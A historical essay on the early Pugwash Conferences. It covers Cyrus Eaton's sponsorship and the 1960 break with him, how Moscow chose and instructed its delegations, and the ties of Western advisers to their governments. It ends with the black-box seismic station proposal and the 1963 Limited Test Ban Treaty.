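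Eaton paid for the first conference, for the second at Lac Beauport in Quebec in March 1958, and for another in Pugwash in August 1959. He also gave $10,000 of the $24,000 donated for the 1958 conference in Austria. His staff were nearly as valuable as his money. His assistant Betty Royon and her helpers processed almost 1,000 pages at Lac Beauport, working nights to have each day's record ready by morning, and later sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists. In June 1959 the committee ran a small conference in Baden, near Vienna, without Eaton's managers, and Rotblat blamed its disappointing results on a "lack of proper organization".

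The American leaders acknowledged that Eaton never tried to choose the participants or dictate the conclusions, but his statements to the press caused trouble. In a national television interview in May 1958, he praised the conferences and compared the FBI to the Gestapo. The House Un-American Activities Committee announced a subpoena but never served it, and most newspapers defended his right to speak. Eaton had also sent the Lac Beauport proceedings to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. When Khrushchev wrote back, Eaton issued a public statement that discussed the conference, although the Continuing Committee had decided to publish nothing. In September he visited Moscow as Khrushchev's guest, wrote an article for the front page of Pravda and travelled on to the conference in Austria, where he gave one of the closing speeches.

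A year later Khrushchev proposed universal disarmament at the United Nations, and Eaton telegraphed the committee's members suggesting they endorse the plan at once. Rabinowitch replied that the conferences could bring scientists together only if their statements did not seem to take sides.

In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. On 19 May Khrushchev waited at a Paris airport for the Eatons' delayed flight. He handed Anne Eaton a bouquet and chatted with the couple in front of the cameras for twenty minutes before his own plane left for East Berlin. The Soviet news agency had already announced that Eaton would receive the Lenin Peace Prize. The ceremony took place in Pugwash that July before about 5,000 people, and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a member of the Continuing Committee, came from Moscow to give a speech. When he accepted the prize,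 Eaton counted the scientists' five meetings among "more than 20 conferences" held under the Pugwash name.

### The break of 1960

The Continuing Committee discussed the problem of Eaton's involvement in June 1960. Russell's wife, Edith, had complained that the latest proceedings, which Eaton's office had prepared, called Eaton the founder of the movement. The Ford Foundation had just refused Pugwash a grant, partly because it found Pugwash too political and partly because it assumed Eaton was already funding it. The Soviet members thought their colleagues were exaggerating the problem. Powell wanted to avoid a formal break with Eaton, and several members feared what Eaton might do with his contacts in the press and government.

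They decided to publish a "true history" of Pugwash and to give Royon's secretarial work at the coming Moscow conference to Vladimir Pavlichenko, an interpreter whom Sachse identifies as a KGB man. Choosing Pavlichenko conflicted with their aim of looking less pro-Soviet, although he was unlikely to issue press releases.

American scientists then began to withdraw from the Moscow conference because they feared attacks during the presidential election. On 10 September Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who later became President Kennedy's science adviser, explained to the committee that the Americans had been working for two years to win their government's support and now seemed close to getting it. He said Eaton's presence would put the conference in an "unfavorable spotlight".

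Three days later a news agency quoted Eaton on the next session of "his" conference. The committee's three American members, Rabinowitch, Brown and the geneticist Bentley Glass, answered with a letter to the newspapers, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reprinted in full. They thanked Eaton for paying for three of the five conferences, but said that because of his "increasingly active and controversial role in political affairs", he could attend in future only as a guest. They also promised to propose a new name. Soviet members opposed the change, and in 1962 Pugwash kept the old name, added "Conferences on Science and World Affairs", and let each national group shorten it. In private, Rabinowitch told Eaton more bluntly that he had treated Pugwash as a "base-ball team" that he owned and ran.

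Sachse attributes the break mainly to American anti-communism in an election year. Rabinowitch had told Rotblat in 1959 that a channel between governments needed the trust of the "establishments", and Eaton was putting that trust at risk. Zaidi thinks historians have been too quick to dismiss Eaton as naive. In Zaidi's account, Eaton sincerely believed that philosophers, artists and business leaders should also talk across the Cold War divide, and he saw the scientists' conference as part of his own series of gatherings. The closed discussions, shared meals and outings of 1957 followed the pattern of the earlier ones. Zaidi argues that the scientists then wrote an official history that treated him only as a source of money.

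Zaidi is persuasive about the debt, since Russell recalled that Eaton's earlier meetings were one reason for accepting the offer. Eaton was also not simply a mouthpiece for Moscow. He expected the Russians to come to accept the American way of life, and the US government was building a secret nuclear bunker under a hotel that his railway owned. But his sincerity did not solve Rabinowitch's problem, which was that officials in Washington could not easily trust messages from Pugwash when its best-known figure had accepted a Soviet prize and wanted it to endorse a Soviet proposal.

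The public still associated Pugwash with Eaton after the letter. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee devoted twelve pages of its May 1961 report on Pugwash to him.

### How the American group paid its way

In the early 1960s the American group stopped accepting Eaton's sponsorship and had to look for other funding. Rubinson, who has gone through the group's accounts, found that its leaders estimated they needed $50,000 in 1963 but in most years had only about half that. In June 1963 Bernard Feld, the MIT physicist who ran the group, wrote that it had "practically no funds at hand". It approached about thirty foundations that year as part of a drive to raise $200,000. Feld counted fifteen as "flops". Nine more had yet to decide, and seven of those later refused.

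The following year the group took in $21,000 and spent all but $500. Most of its money went on travel, including $6,300 for one conference in Udaipur, India. Each national group also owed a contribution to Rotblat's office in London. The Americans hoped to send $8,000 in 1964 but sent $3,900. The Soviet Academy of Sciences contributed only $3,000 in Western currency, plus a credit for 5,000 roubles, most of which the office could not use.

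Politics was only part of the reason. The Rockefeller Foundation said it did not support conferences, and Feld reported in 1965 that most of the group's old supporters were now giving to civil rights. Still, in 1964 Brown described the larger foundations as "jittery".

The Ford Foundation's behaviour suggests that dropping Eaton helped somewhat. Its representatives first asked for Rabinowitch to be replaced by somebody more "reliable". The group kept him, and Ford still helped pay for the 1961 conferences in Vermont. Ford then spent its money elsewhere for a time, before returning in 1965 with grants that at one point reached about $20,000 a year. Foundation money also raised suspicions, and by 1967 Feld was checking whether any of it had come from the CIA.

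That January John Voss, an officer of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences who helped raise money for the group, asked Feld whether Eaton was among the "untouchables". Apparently he was not, because Voss later asked Eaton for $10,000 towards that year's conference in Ronneby, Sweden. The year before, Eaton had written to the American group that militant anti-communists were taking over the conferences, a charge Feld considered absurd.

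The request did not contradict the letter of 1960, which had ruled Eaton out as a sponsor but had not objected to smaller gifts. The group's records for September 1962 list $1,200 from him, and Anne Eaton gave $500 in 1963. The Americans had been embarrassed that a friend of Khrushchev's paid for whole conferences and called them his own. One donation among many to a meeting in Sweden was much less likely to embarrass them, and the group was too short of money to be selective about donors.

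## How Moscow chose and instructed its delegations, 1955–1972

Soviet scientists needed permission from the top of the Communist Party to attend Pugwash, while American scientists had to find the money. Using the records of the Soviet Pugwash committee, the historian Fabian Lüscher shows in the volume edited by Kraft and Sachse that Soviet delegates travelled with written instructions and a KGB minder, and reported to their superiors when they got home. Rotblat's claim, in an interview held by the National Security Archive, that people came to the meetings without "any preconceived ideas or a remit" was therefore untrue of the Soviet side.

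### From approval to report

The Party leadership was already approving scientists' replies and delegations before Pugwash began. In June 1955 the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn cautiously agreed to Russell's draft of the Manifesto and asked to edit the text in person. The Presidium of the Party's Central Committee (the Politburo's name at the time) had approved his reply. The editing never happened, which may be part of the reason no Soviet scientist signed. That August a group of parliamentarians held a conference in London to discuss the Manifesto. A vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a deputy foreign minister put together a delegation of four, and the Presidium endorsed it.

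The Academy handled Pugwash for the Party, and Alexander Topchiev was in charge. He was a chemist who had joined the Party in 1932 and was the Academy's vice-president and chief scientific secretary. He reported on his foreign trips to the Central Committee or even directly to Khrushchev. In October 1956 Russell met him in the Welsh village of Chirk and explained that people would attend the planned conference as scientists, not politicians. Russell also asked what he thought of the uprising in Hungary, which had begun two days earlier. According to his own notes, Topchiev replied that he had no Soviet newspapers to hand and that the English ones contradicted each other.

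For the first conference, Russell invited Pyotr Kapitza, one of the most famous Soviet physicists, and Nikolai Nuzhdin. According to Doubravka Olšáková, another contributor to the volume, Moscow stopped both from going and sent Topchiev, Skobeltsyn and the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin instead. The Presidium also approved the KGB interpreter Vladimir Pavlichenko as Topchiev's aide. An article on the science website Scientific Russia praises Pugwash for inviting everyone personally and lists Pavlichenko only as an Academy official.

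The Party quickly made use of the Pugwash conference. On 2 August 1957, at Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko's suggestion, the Central Committee ordered extensive press coverage and a large conference in Moscow, which the delegates were to promote among their new Western contacts. By 13 August officials had collected signatures from 198 scientists for a statement that praised Pugwash and backed the latest Soviet proposal, a halt to nuclear tests without inspection. Three days later Topchiev and Skobeltsyn published almost identical articles, in Pravda and Izvestiya respectively. In September more than 2,000 scholars met in Moscow, where the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov said that Soviet scientists were happy to find that their government shared their opinion. In November Rabinowitch wrote an optimistic article about the Soviet press reaction.

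Topchiev gave his own report to the Academy's leaders on 9 August. He mentioned fierce political disagreements, especially with the Americans, but did not describe them. He concluded that scientists with different convictions could find a "common language". The Western organisers gave much the same explanation for the meeting's success. Topchiev needed the idea to persuade his superiors that further meetings were worthwhile. Later Soviet reports have the same two parts: an assurance that the delegates had conceded nothing and an argument for going again. Lüscher calls this use of Party vocabulary to show loyalty "speaking Bolshevik", a phrase from the historian Stephen Kotkin.

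### Instructions for Lac Beauport, Kitzbühel and Baden

The Academy issued twelve pages of instructions for the second conference, at Lac Beauport in spring 1958, and Lüscher treats them as the Party's. The delegates' main task was to "mobilize scientists to fight for the ban of atomic and hydrogen weapons" and for an end to tests. The delegates were to open with a statement on the state of disarmament and then present "their" proposals. They were also to bring up Sputnik, launched the previous October, and tell the conference that mankind had to choose between peaceful coexistence and nuclear war. Everyone present knew that a rocket able to launch a satellite might also carry a warhead, so this was a threat as well as an appeal for peace.

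The passage on radiation required more of the delegates as scientists. They were to stress the cancer, leukaemia and genetic damage that weapons fallout might cause, while maintaining that peaceful nuclear fuel and reactors posed no danger at all. But Soviet research on low doses of radiation had barely begun, and a reactor accident could expose people to radiation just as a weapons test could. A delegate who followed this instruction was a stealth advocate in Pielke's sense.

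For Kitzbühel that September, the Academy told the delegates to get the conference to condemn American and British military action in the Middle East, where American troops had landed in Lebanon in July. They were also to make "propaganda of the achievements of Soviet science and technics". Topchiev read out a telegram of welcome from Khrushchev. Some Western participants took the telegram as proof that Soviet scientists merely "repeated the position of the Soviet government". Topchiev told the Academy that his delegation had persuaded them to see it instead as "colorful evidence of the influence Soviet scientists have on governmental practice". He also described the declaration issued in Vienna as a Soviet victory over forceful opposition.

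Neither claim can be taken on trust, since Topchiev was reporting on his own performance. But the remark about influence was clever, because it answered the Western suspicion and suggested to his superiors in Moscow that scientists had something to tell them. It also came at a bad time. Khrushchev had suspended Soviet nuclear tests in March, while the Americans and British carried on with theirs, and he resumed testing ten days after the Vienna press conference.

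By the time of the Baden conference in June 1959, all three nuclear powers had stopped testing, but their negotiators in Geneva were deadlocked over a permanent ban. The Soviet Academy of Sciences told its delegates to insist on the fastest possible end to every kind of test and to refute the "unjustified objections" of the Americans and British, who doubted that the proposed controls could detect explosions underground or at high altitude. Rotblat remembered the discussions as "very heated". The instructions probably contributed to this, and they left the Soviet delegates badly placed to help solve the technical problems behind the objections.

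Still, the directives are better evidence of what Moscow wanted than of what its scientists did. Almost no record survives of the informal conversations, where the delegates could most easily depart from their instructions.

### Topchiev and Szilard's paper

At Lac Beauport Leo Szilard had proposed that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists meet privately to talk about disarmament. Topchiev liked the idea. He, Igor Kurchatov (the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme) and Efim Slavsky (the minister responsible for it) put it to Khrushchev in June 1958. They attached a memorandum calling for a relaxation in all aspects of relations with the West and describing the world as split in two, "like the atom". The Presidium of the Central Committee agreed on 17 June. No meeting took place that year, but the idea led in 1960 to the first session of what became the Soviet-American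 Disarmament Study Group (SADS).

Szilard's next initiative was harder to handle. In September 1959 he wrote to Khrushchev through Topchiev and enclosed his latest Pugwash paper. Szilard was arguing that the two powers could live with nuclear weapons if each was certain that a war would destroy it too, while Soviet policy called for complete disarmament.

Topchiev gave everything to the Central Committee on 9 October with a covering letter. He reminded its members that Szilard had repeatedly defended the "balance of terror" at Pugwash. The new paper, he wrote, was basically an appeal to legalise nuclear weapons and to draw up a "cynical price list of cities liable for mutual annihilation". He advised against printing it in the Soviet press because any newspaper that published it would have to add sharp criticism, which would hardly help relations with a Pugwash participant.

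The harsh summary protected Topchiev, because no reader could accuse him of sharing Szilard's opinions. The advice spared Szilard a public attack and kept their correspondence going. Most importantly, the paper itself went to the Central Committee, where anyone who doubted the summary could check it. Topchiev thus acted as an opinionated broker for an argument his government rejected. Ordinary Soviet readers lost out, because they never saw a well-known opponent of the arms race disagree with official policy. Khrushchev did not answer the letter.

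### Two accounts of the Moscow conference

That same month Topchiev asked the Central Committee to let Pugwash meet in Moscow, which he said would be "politically advantageous for us", and it agreed. After the U-2 incident in May 1960, Topchiev wrote to Rabinowitch to protest and sent copies to the rest of the Continuing Committee, encouraging its members to criticise the United States in public. Rabinowitch replied that they were all unhappy about the setback to relations, and that he wanted to keep Pugwash going because it might help in such a crisis.

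The conference finally opened on 27 November 1960, after the American presidential election. Topchiev led by far the largest Soviet delegation yet. It included Kapitza, the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and Kurchatov's successor, Anatoly Aleksandrov. Izvestiya put the event on its front page.

According to the official statement, the discussions "proceeded in a cordial and constructive atmosphere". But in their internal report that December, the Soviet delegates told the leadership that American accusations and the resulting arguments had shaped the conference from the start. They said the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty had repeatedly provoked disputes. They were more positive about the private meeting with the Americans that followed, which they described as candid, but again assured the leadership that they had kept to the Party line. Two of the delegates, Vasily Emelyanov and Evgeny Fedorov,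 worried that the US government and press would obstruct further exchanges.

The secret account may be slanted too, because the Soviet delegates had as much reason to play up the quarrels as the organisers had to play them down. A delegate who reported a pleasant week with the Americans might have had to explain what he had given away. Lüscher points out that the instructions made many of the arguments almost predetermined, so there were probably real clashes, but a heated meeting can still be useful. Jerome Wiesner also took a report back to Washington, so both governments were better informed about the conference than people who had only the public statement.

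### Pavlichenko and the scientists who ignored him

Rotblat described the minders in *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, an interview by the Canadian sociologist Metta Spencer. In 1957 Topchiev spoke no English, and Pavlichenko altered his words in translation. Rabinowitch, who had grown up in St Petersburg, would point out that Topchiev had said something else. Rotblat also openly challenged passages in Soviet papers that did not fit the rest, saying they had been added. He told the National Security Archive that the minders gradually stopped this tampering. But minders were still present in 1973, when another KGB man, whose name seems to have been Sokolov, publicly rebuked Emelyanov at a meeting. Emelyanov had run the state committee on atomic energy, but even he could not answer back.

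Rotblat distinguished the people who enforced or recited the Party line from genuine scientists, whom he said even the Soviet government "could not suppress". His examples were Kapitza, the fusion researcher Lev Artsimovich and the physicist Igor Tamm, who all spoke their minds. He found Georgy Arbatov, the director of Moscow's US and Canada institute, less forthcoming and called him a politician, "a different animal". He also claimed that when Pugwash wanted independent scientists from the Soviet Union, they came.

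Kapitza's case contradicts that last claim. Moscow kept him away in 1957 and for years afterwards let him travel only to socialist countries. He attended just one Pugwash meeting in the first decade (Spencer 2007, *Pugwash and the Bomb*). Rotblat remembered that some outspoken people stopped coming, and presumed that their frankness was the reason. Fame gave scientists some freedom to speak at conferences, but Moscow could still keep them from attending.

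Topchiev does not fit either of Rotblat's groups. Rotblat called him an "ardent communist" who nevertheless saw that the arms race would lead to catastrophe. Ruth Adams, a Western colleague, remembered him in Spencer's *The impact of Pugwash* as "a very courageous man". Even Pavlichenko was more than a spy. He co-wrote three Soviet books about Pugwash between 1960 and 1967, and he was still a useful contact almost thirty years after Nova Scotia. In September 1986, Pugwash's Geneva office told the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson that Pavlichenko was in the city for negotiations and had called that morning, stressing that he and a man named Chervov had arranged Meselson's trip to Moscow using separate channels.

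### Prague under instruction

Moscow also decided which scientists its allies sent. In July 1960 František Šorm, the president of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences, decided to ignore Russell's invitation to the Moscow conference. Soviet officials made the Czechoslovak Communist Party reverse the decision and dictated who should go. At the end of the conference, members of the Soviet, Czechoslovak and Polish academies met to discuss coordinating their national committees. The secretary of the Czechoslovak committee, Theodor Němec, was a long-term agent of both Czechoslovak and Soviet intelligence.

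Yet the Czechoslovaks went on to use Pugwash for their own projects. In 1964 they hosted a conference in Karlovy Vary, which the Harvard professor Henry Kissinger attended. Antonín Šnejdárek, who chaired a Pugwash group on European security, then wanted to found an international peace institute in Eastern Europe and to bring Kissinger, Doty and a third Harvard professor to Prague in May 1965. The Czechoslovak Party leadership, under pressure from Moscow, rejected both plans. Šnejdárek warned his academy that the Americans would probably take their questions about Germany to the Poles instead. In 1967, however, his group met in Mariánské Lázně, Czechoslovakia, with Soviet approval.

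This limited freedom ended when Warsaw Pact armies occupied Czechoslovakia in August 1968. Pugwash met in Nice a few weeks later, but the Soviets had ordered Šorm and the microbiologist Ivan Málek, a member of the Continuing Committee, to stay in Prague. Only Němec came. He may have been an intelligence agent, but he defended his country's reforms and appealed to the principle that no state may intervene by force in another's affairs. In October 1969, at a meeting in Sochi, Němec asked the Continuing Committee not to discuss Czechoslovakia. Šnejdárek emigrated to France, and a Polish scientist took Málek's place on the committee.

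The Czechoslovak case shows how fragile a relationship with a state-selected delegation could be. Western participants had spent years getting to know Šorm, Málek and Šnejdárek, and lost all three as contacts because Moscow changed its policy.

### What selection was worth

The American physicist Victor Weisskopf accepted that Soviet delegates spoke for their government while he and his Western colleagues spoke for themselves. In his memoirs he counted this as an advantage, because people so close to power could take an idea straight to the leadership. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study of unofficial diplomacy, Rani also includes good access to official decision makers among the things that make such talks succeed.

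Spencer goes further and argues that the West influenced the East more than the reverse. Her reason is that some Soviet scientists had a say in policy as long as the leader favoured them, whereas Western scientists had less power than mass protest movements. She is not a neutral judge, being a long-time member of the Canadian Pugwash group, and her claim about Western scientists is weakened by the fact that some Western participants advised presidents. But she is right that a government that sends trusted people abroad to make its case also exposes them to the other side's.

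The arrangement was nonetheless unequal. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, caution against treating it as a contrast between free Western scientists and controlled Eastern ones. American participants sometimes kept in close touch with the White House, partly to impress their foreign counterparts. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of an official arms control advisory board to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists under Pugwash auspices. Other governments, including China's, also had national strategies, and the Chinese government controlled its delegation.

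Rotblat refused when Western governments tried to tell him whom to invite and what to discuss, but Topchiev could not refuse the Central Committee. An American physicist who ignored the State Department's wishes might lose an advisory post, while a Soviet scientist who openly challenged official policy risked prison.

The inequality did the most damage when Pugwash issued public statements. When a conference called for an end to nuclear tests, the Americans who agreed were often pressing their government to change its policy, while the Soviet delegates were endorsing their government's existing one. Moscow could advertise the statement at home as scientific approval of its policy, and American critics could say that the conference had adopted the Soviet position. Moscow's selection of delegates mattered less in private talks, provided the delegates passed on what they heard. Topchiev did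 this at least twice, with Szilard's proposal for private talks and with a paper he disliked.

### Millionshchikov's group

Topchiev died in December 1962. Vladimir Kirillin, a physicist and Party official, led the Soviet group until 1964, when the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov took over. Millionshchikov too was a vice-president of the Academy, and he presided over a Soviet parliament. Rotblat thought him close to the centre of government. Lüscher finds that under Millionshchikov the Soviet participants increasingly set their own agendas and became more established at home as experts on nuclear policy.

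The Party still controlled travel, as the Czechoslovaks found in 1968, and minders still came with the delegations. But Millionshchikov had the standing to argue with officials as well as report to them. Rotblat said that Millionshchikov presented the Soviet government's view on missile defence at Pugwash and the Western view in Moscow, and that the Western participants eventually persuaded him. Rotblat had not heard what Millionshchikov said in Moscow, but inferred it from the detailed questions he brought back to the next conference.

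The Soviet group also began to justify itself differently. Topchiev's delegates had defended their trips by showing that they had followed instructions. In a September 1972 report that Matthew Evangelista later found in the Moscow archives, Millionshchikov reviewed fifteen years of Pugwash to persuade the authorities to keep supporting it. That year he also credited the conferences with proposals that negotiators had used in half a dozen agreements, including the test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the treaty limiting missile defences. Spencer knew of no independent proof for most of these claims, but she thought there was abundant evidence for the one about the missile defence treaty.

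## Government insiders, the test ban and the Senate's attack, 1958–1963

Unlike Moscow, Western governments did not choose their countries' Pugwash participants, but by the early 1960s several of those participants were advising their governments on nuclear weapons. These advisers could tell a president or prime minister what Soviet scientists thought of a test ban, but their official ties were hard to reconcile with the rule that everyone attended Pugwash as an individual.

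### Wiesner and the President's Science Advisory Committee

The scientists' main route to power in the United States was the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). President Eisenhower set it up in 1957 as a counterweight to the Atomic Energy Commission and to Edward Teller, the physicist who argued most loudly for more and bigger bombs. Paul Rubinson writes in the volume edited by Kraft and Sachse that the committee's members encouraged talks with Moscow, but always in technical terms, arguing that arms control would make the United States safer.

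Jerome Wiesner, an electronics expert from MIT, belonged to the committee and went to the Lac Beauport conference in spring 1958. When he returned, he told the committee and the president that a test ban would not endanger the United States, because no amount of Soviet testing would make American weapons less valuable. The test ban was the subject on which Pugwash had most to offer, and nine of the first eleven conferences dealt with some aspect of it.

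Few other Pugwash scientists got a hearing from Eisenhower's staff. In late March 1960 Eugene Rabinowitch visited George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist and Eisenhower's second science adviser. Kistiakowsky wrote in his diary that Rabinowitch gave him a "hard sell" and that he replied, "I am not at all sure about the value of these conferences." Rubinson warns against assuming that suspicion of communism prompted the remark.

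Many scientists shared Kistiakowsky's doubts. Only 20 per cent of those in Western countries returned Joseph Rotblat's first questionnaire about Pugwash, so he sent British scientists a second one asking why. This time 90 per cent replied, which Rotblat attributed to the stamped envelope. He told his colleagues that 48 per cent of British scientists were in favour of Pugwash, 27 per cent against and 25 per cent indifferent.

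Most of the reasons given for ignoring the first form were harmless. Eighteen per cent had mislaid it, and 15 per cent said they never answered questionnaires on principle. Only 7.5 per cent disagreed with Pugwash's ideas, and another 2 per cent with the views of its committee. Rotblat was pleased, but Rubinson sees signs of unease that Rotblat overlooked. Support from almost half was respectable for such a young network, but too little for Pugwash to claim to speak for the profession.

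The Moscow conference of 1960 took place between John F. Kennedy's election and inauguration. Wiesner told the State Department afterwards that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban, and a few weeks later he was in the White House as Kennedy's science adviser. Carl Kaysen, another Kennedy official, remembered him as "a driving force to do something about the test ban negotiations". Wiesner wrote in 1987 that the Soviet contacts he had made at Pugwash were "very important" to that effort. Both men gave these accounts decades later, and neither tied the contacts to a particular decision.

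Wiesner argued for policies inside the government as well as reporting on Soviet opinion. In 1962 Time reported that he wanted the United States to drop its demand for listening posts on Soviet soil and rely instead on long-range instruments and inspections of suspicious events. American instruments had just detected a French underground test in the Sahara from more than 5,000 miles away. Kennedy heard both the reports and the recommendations from Wiesner, so he could at least allow for Wiesner's preferences when weighing the reports.

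Paul Doty also had connections to PSAC. When the Ford Foundation asked the American group for a more "reliable" leader than Rabinowitch, it meant someone like Doty. The Soviet delegates had complained that same winter that he kept starting arguments, which probably didn't hurt his standing in Washington. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences steered American participation from 1961 (Boyd 2022, *Summer 2022 Bulletin*), and Doty was one of the members who had got the Academy involved.

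### To whom the insiders owed candour

Pugwash held two conferences in England in 1962, a small one in Cambridge in August and a large one in London in September. William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, took part in the Cambridge conference, and Solly Zuckerman, the Defence Ministry's chief scientific adviser, attended as an observer. Both names appear on a list attached to *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (1963), a private memorandum by Brennan, an American strategist at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation near New York.

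Brennan described how a Pentagon official airmailed to London copies of a speech that Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, had given that August. In it, Gilpatric treated Soviet security worries with unusual seriousness. Brennan and the Harvard economist Wassily Leontief gave copies to most of the Soviet participants who knew English. One of these participants said he could agree with at least 60 per cent of the speech and promised to have it translated for Alexander Topchiev.

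In another conversation, General Nikolai Talensky said that a friend who commanded a Soviet division might fire its nuclear weapons without permission if the division were about to be destroyed. Brennan suggested fitting such weapons with combination locks that only a higher headquarters could open. Talensky objected that some clever fellow like Teller would find a way round the lock. Lev Artsimovich studied a sketch of the scheme for less than a minute, pointed out that the headquarters would become a very attractive target, and took the sketch away in his pocket.

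Brennan gave Artsimovich the idea of weapon locks, which is hard to object to because it might prevent an accidental war. But he did not tell him whether Western weapons had such locks, and he later used the Russians' reactions to guess whether Soviet weapons had them. His memorandum also attributed remarks to Soviet participants by name, contrary to the Pugwash rule. The Soviet delegates had done the same to Doty in their report on the Moscow conference. Talensky boasted to Brennan about mobile missiles, and Brennan suspected he was counting on someone to write it down.

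In September 1963 the Foreign Office asked the British embassy who the American delegates to the next conference in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, would be, and whether Washington planned to plant official views there. The embassy replied that the Americans were "very relaxed" but hoped the scientists would drop disarmament for uncontroversial subjects such as helping poor countries develop. Some people in British Pugwash worried about pressure from Washington. In 1962 its publicity officer, Wayland Young, had asked whether an American publisher would leave a planned Pugwash journal more exposed to political pressure than a British one.

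The American government tried to limit what its own advisers did. When Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, the Federation of American Scientists complained that the law required a full FBI loyalty investigation of every employee, consultant and contractor before the agency could pay them. The State Department also banned members of the agency's advisory board from bilateral contacts through Pugwash, as Evangelista and colleagues note. The ban kept some of the best-informed Americans out of these discussions, but it also reduced the risk that Soviet scientists would mistake an adviser's own idea for the president's.

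A fair rule would have required an adviser to report accurately to his government and protect its secrets, to tell the Soviet participants whether he was speaking for himself, and to be honest with everyone in the room about where his material came from. Brennan and Leontief could hand over Gilpatric's speech under this rule because it had Gilpatric's name on it, but a scientist who presented a Foreign Office brief as his own opinion would have broken it.

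### The black boxes

By 1962 the test-ban talks had been stuck for years on underground explosions. In summer 1958 experts from both blocs had met in Geneva to study how to detect tests. The National Security Archive lists the methods they studied as air sampling, acoustics, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals. The main evidence of an underground test was seismic waves. Detecting that the ground had shaken and identifying the cause were separate problems, and the long quarrel over inspectors arose from the second.

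At the London conference in September, a group of scientists proposed putting unmanned seismic stations on the territory of the nuclear powers. Each would contain sealed recording equipment, soon known as a "black box". Outsiders would collect the data under an agreed system, but no foreign staff would have to live at the station. With better records from close to the source, seismologists could identify more tremors as earthquakes, leaving fewer to inspect.

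Three weeks after the conference ended on 7 September, Khrushchev put the idea to Kennedy in a letter. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962), he offered to accept two or three automatic stations inside each nuclear state, in the areas with the most earthquakes, and more near the borders. He maintained that existing instruments were good enough and that he was agreeing only to reassure the Americans. He had heard that "very prominent" American scientists had approved the proposal in London, as had the Soviet ones, and wrote, "So it appears that the scientists are already in agreement."

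Kennedy discussed the letter the next day with Charles Bohlen and Llewellyn Thompson, both former ambassadors to Moscow. *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, records Bohlen asking whether Khrushchev had ever proposed such stations before. Thompson thought that if the stations sent their readings by radio, it would at least be a warning if one stopped transmitting, but he did not know how effective they would be.

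Kennedy, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, called the idea interesting but said it would take many more than two or three stations, along with a modest number of inspections. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament on 22 November that a large number of boxes would need many people to service and replace them, and that somebody might interfere with the instruments, which experts called "spoofing" (Hansard, 1962).

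Kennedy made the most precise objection in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963), which he sent on 28 December 1962 and released in January. Khrushchev had named three sites for stations, all outside the most active earthquake zones. Kennedy wrote that stations there would help with detection but would do much less to show that a given tremor was an earthquake. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka and several near Tashkent, though others in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan might reduce the number needed on Soviet soil. He also wanted American or international observers to visit periodically and set up their own portable seismometers.

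On 7 January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations. The governments could bargain over these stations, but they made no progress on the number of inspections. The United States had reduced its demand from between twelve and twenty a year to between eight and ten, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had hinted at two to four, which Dean denied. Khrushchev also wanted to confine inspectors to earthquake regions, but an unexplained tremor would be most suspicious in a region without earthquakes. When American and Soviet officials met that month, the Soviet officials said their country already had more than seventy seismic stations, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*.

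The proposal failed mainly because Moscow saw the boxes as a replacement for all but a token number of inspections, while London and Washington saw them as a supplement. According to FAS, there were hints in February that the Americans might accept fewer than eight inspections if the other checks were foolproof, but Khrushchev did not go above three. Kennedy also needed a treaty that the Senate would approve.

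By the end of 1962 no government wanted to be named as the source of the proposal. Khrushchev had credited it to two British scientists, Penney and the geophysicist Edward Bullard, and Kennedy did the same in October. Macmillan told Parliament that it came from three Americans and three Soviets. In December Kennedy wrote that officials had reported it to him as a Soviet proposal. He said that the Americans who signed it had not consulted the government, that none of them was a seismologist, and that their agreement meant only that the subject deserved further study.

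Khrushchev may have misunderstood what their signatures meant, since a Soviet scientist would hardly have signed such a paper without approval. The physicist Freeman Dyson (1962), who attended both English conferences, wrote in *Pugwash 1962* that it was almost impossible for a Russian to grasp "a government being unable to do whatever it decides to do". But Khrushchev may also have understood and used the signatures to pressure Kennedy.

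The American signatories had gone beyond brokering. They could have privately given Wiesner the valuable news that the Soviets might accept automatic stations on their soil. Instead, they signed a joint paper that Khrushchev could cite against their own president's position. In the Americans' defence, the Soviet participants seem to have needed a text. At Cambridge they pressed every working group for an agreed statement, which they promised to circulate at a high level in Moscow. Without a signed proposal, Khrushchev might never have made his offer.

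### Who deserves credit for the treaty

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but underground testing continued. The treaty did not provide for black boxes or inspectors, because each country could detect the banned tests with its own instruments.

The main disagreement over a limited treaty was about timing, not science. In September 1962 Khrushchev was willing to sign one if all sides also stopped testing underground for up to five years while they negotiated a ban on underground tests. If they had not agreed by then, he would consider himself free to test anywhere. Kennedy replied that he could not ask the Senate to approve a treaty that might be abandoned in this way. They reached agreement after Khrushchev dropped the condition in July 1963.

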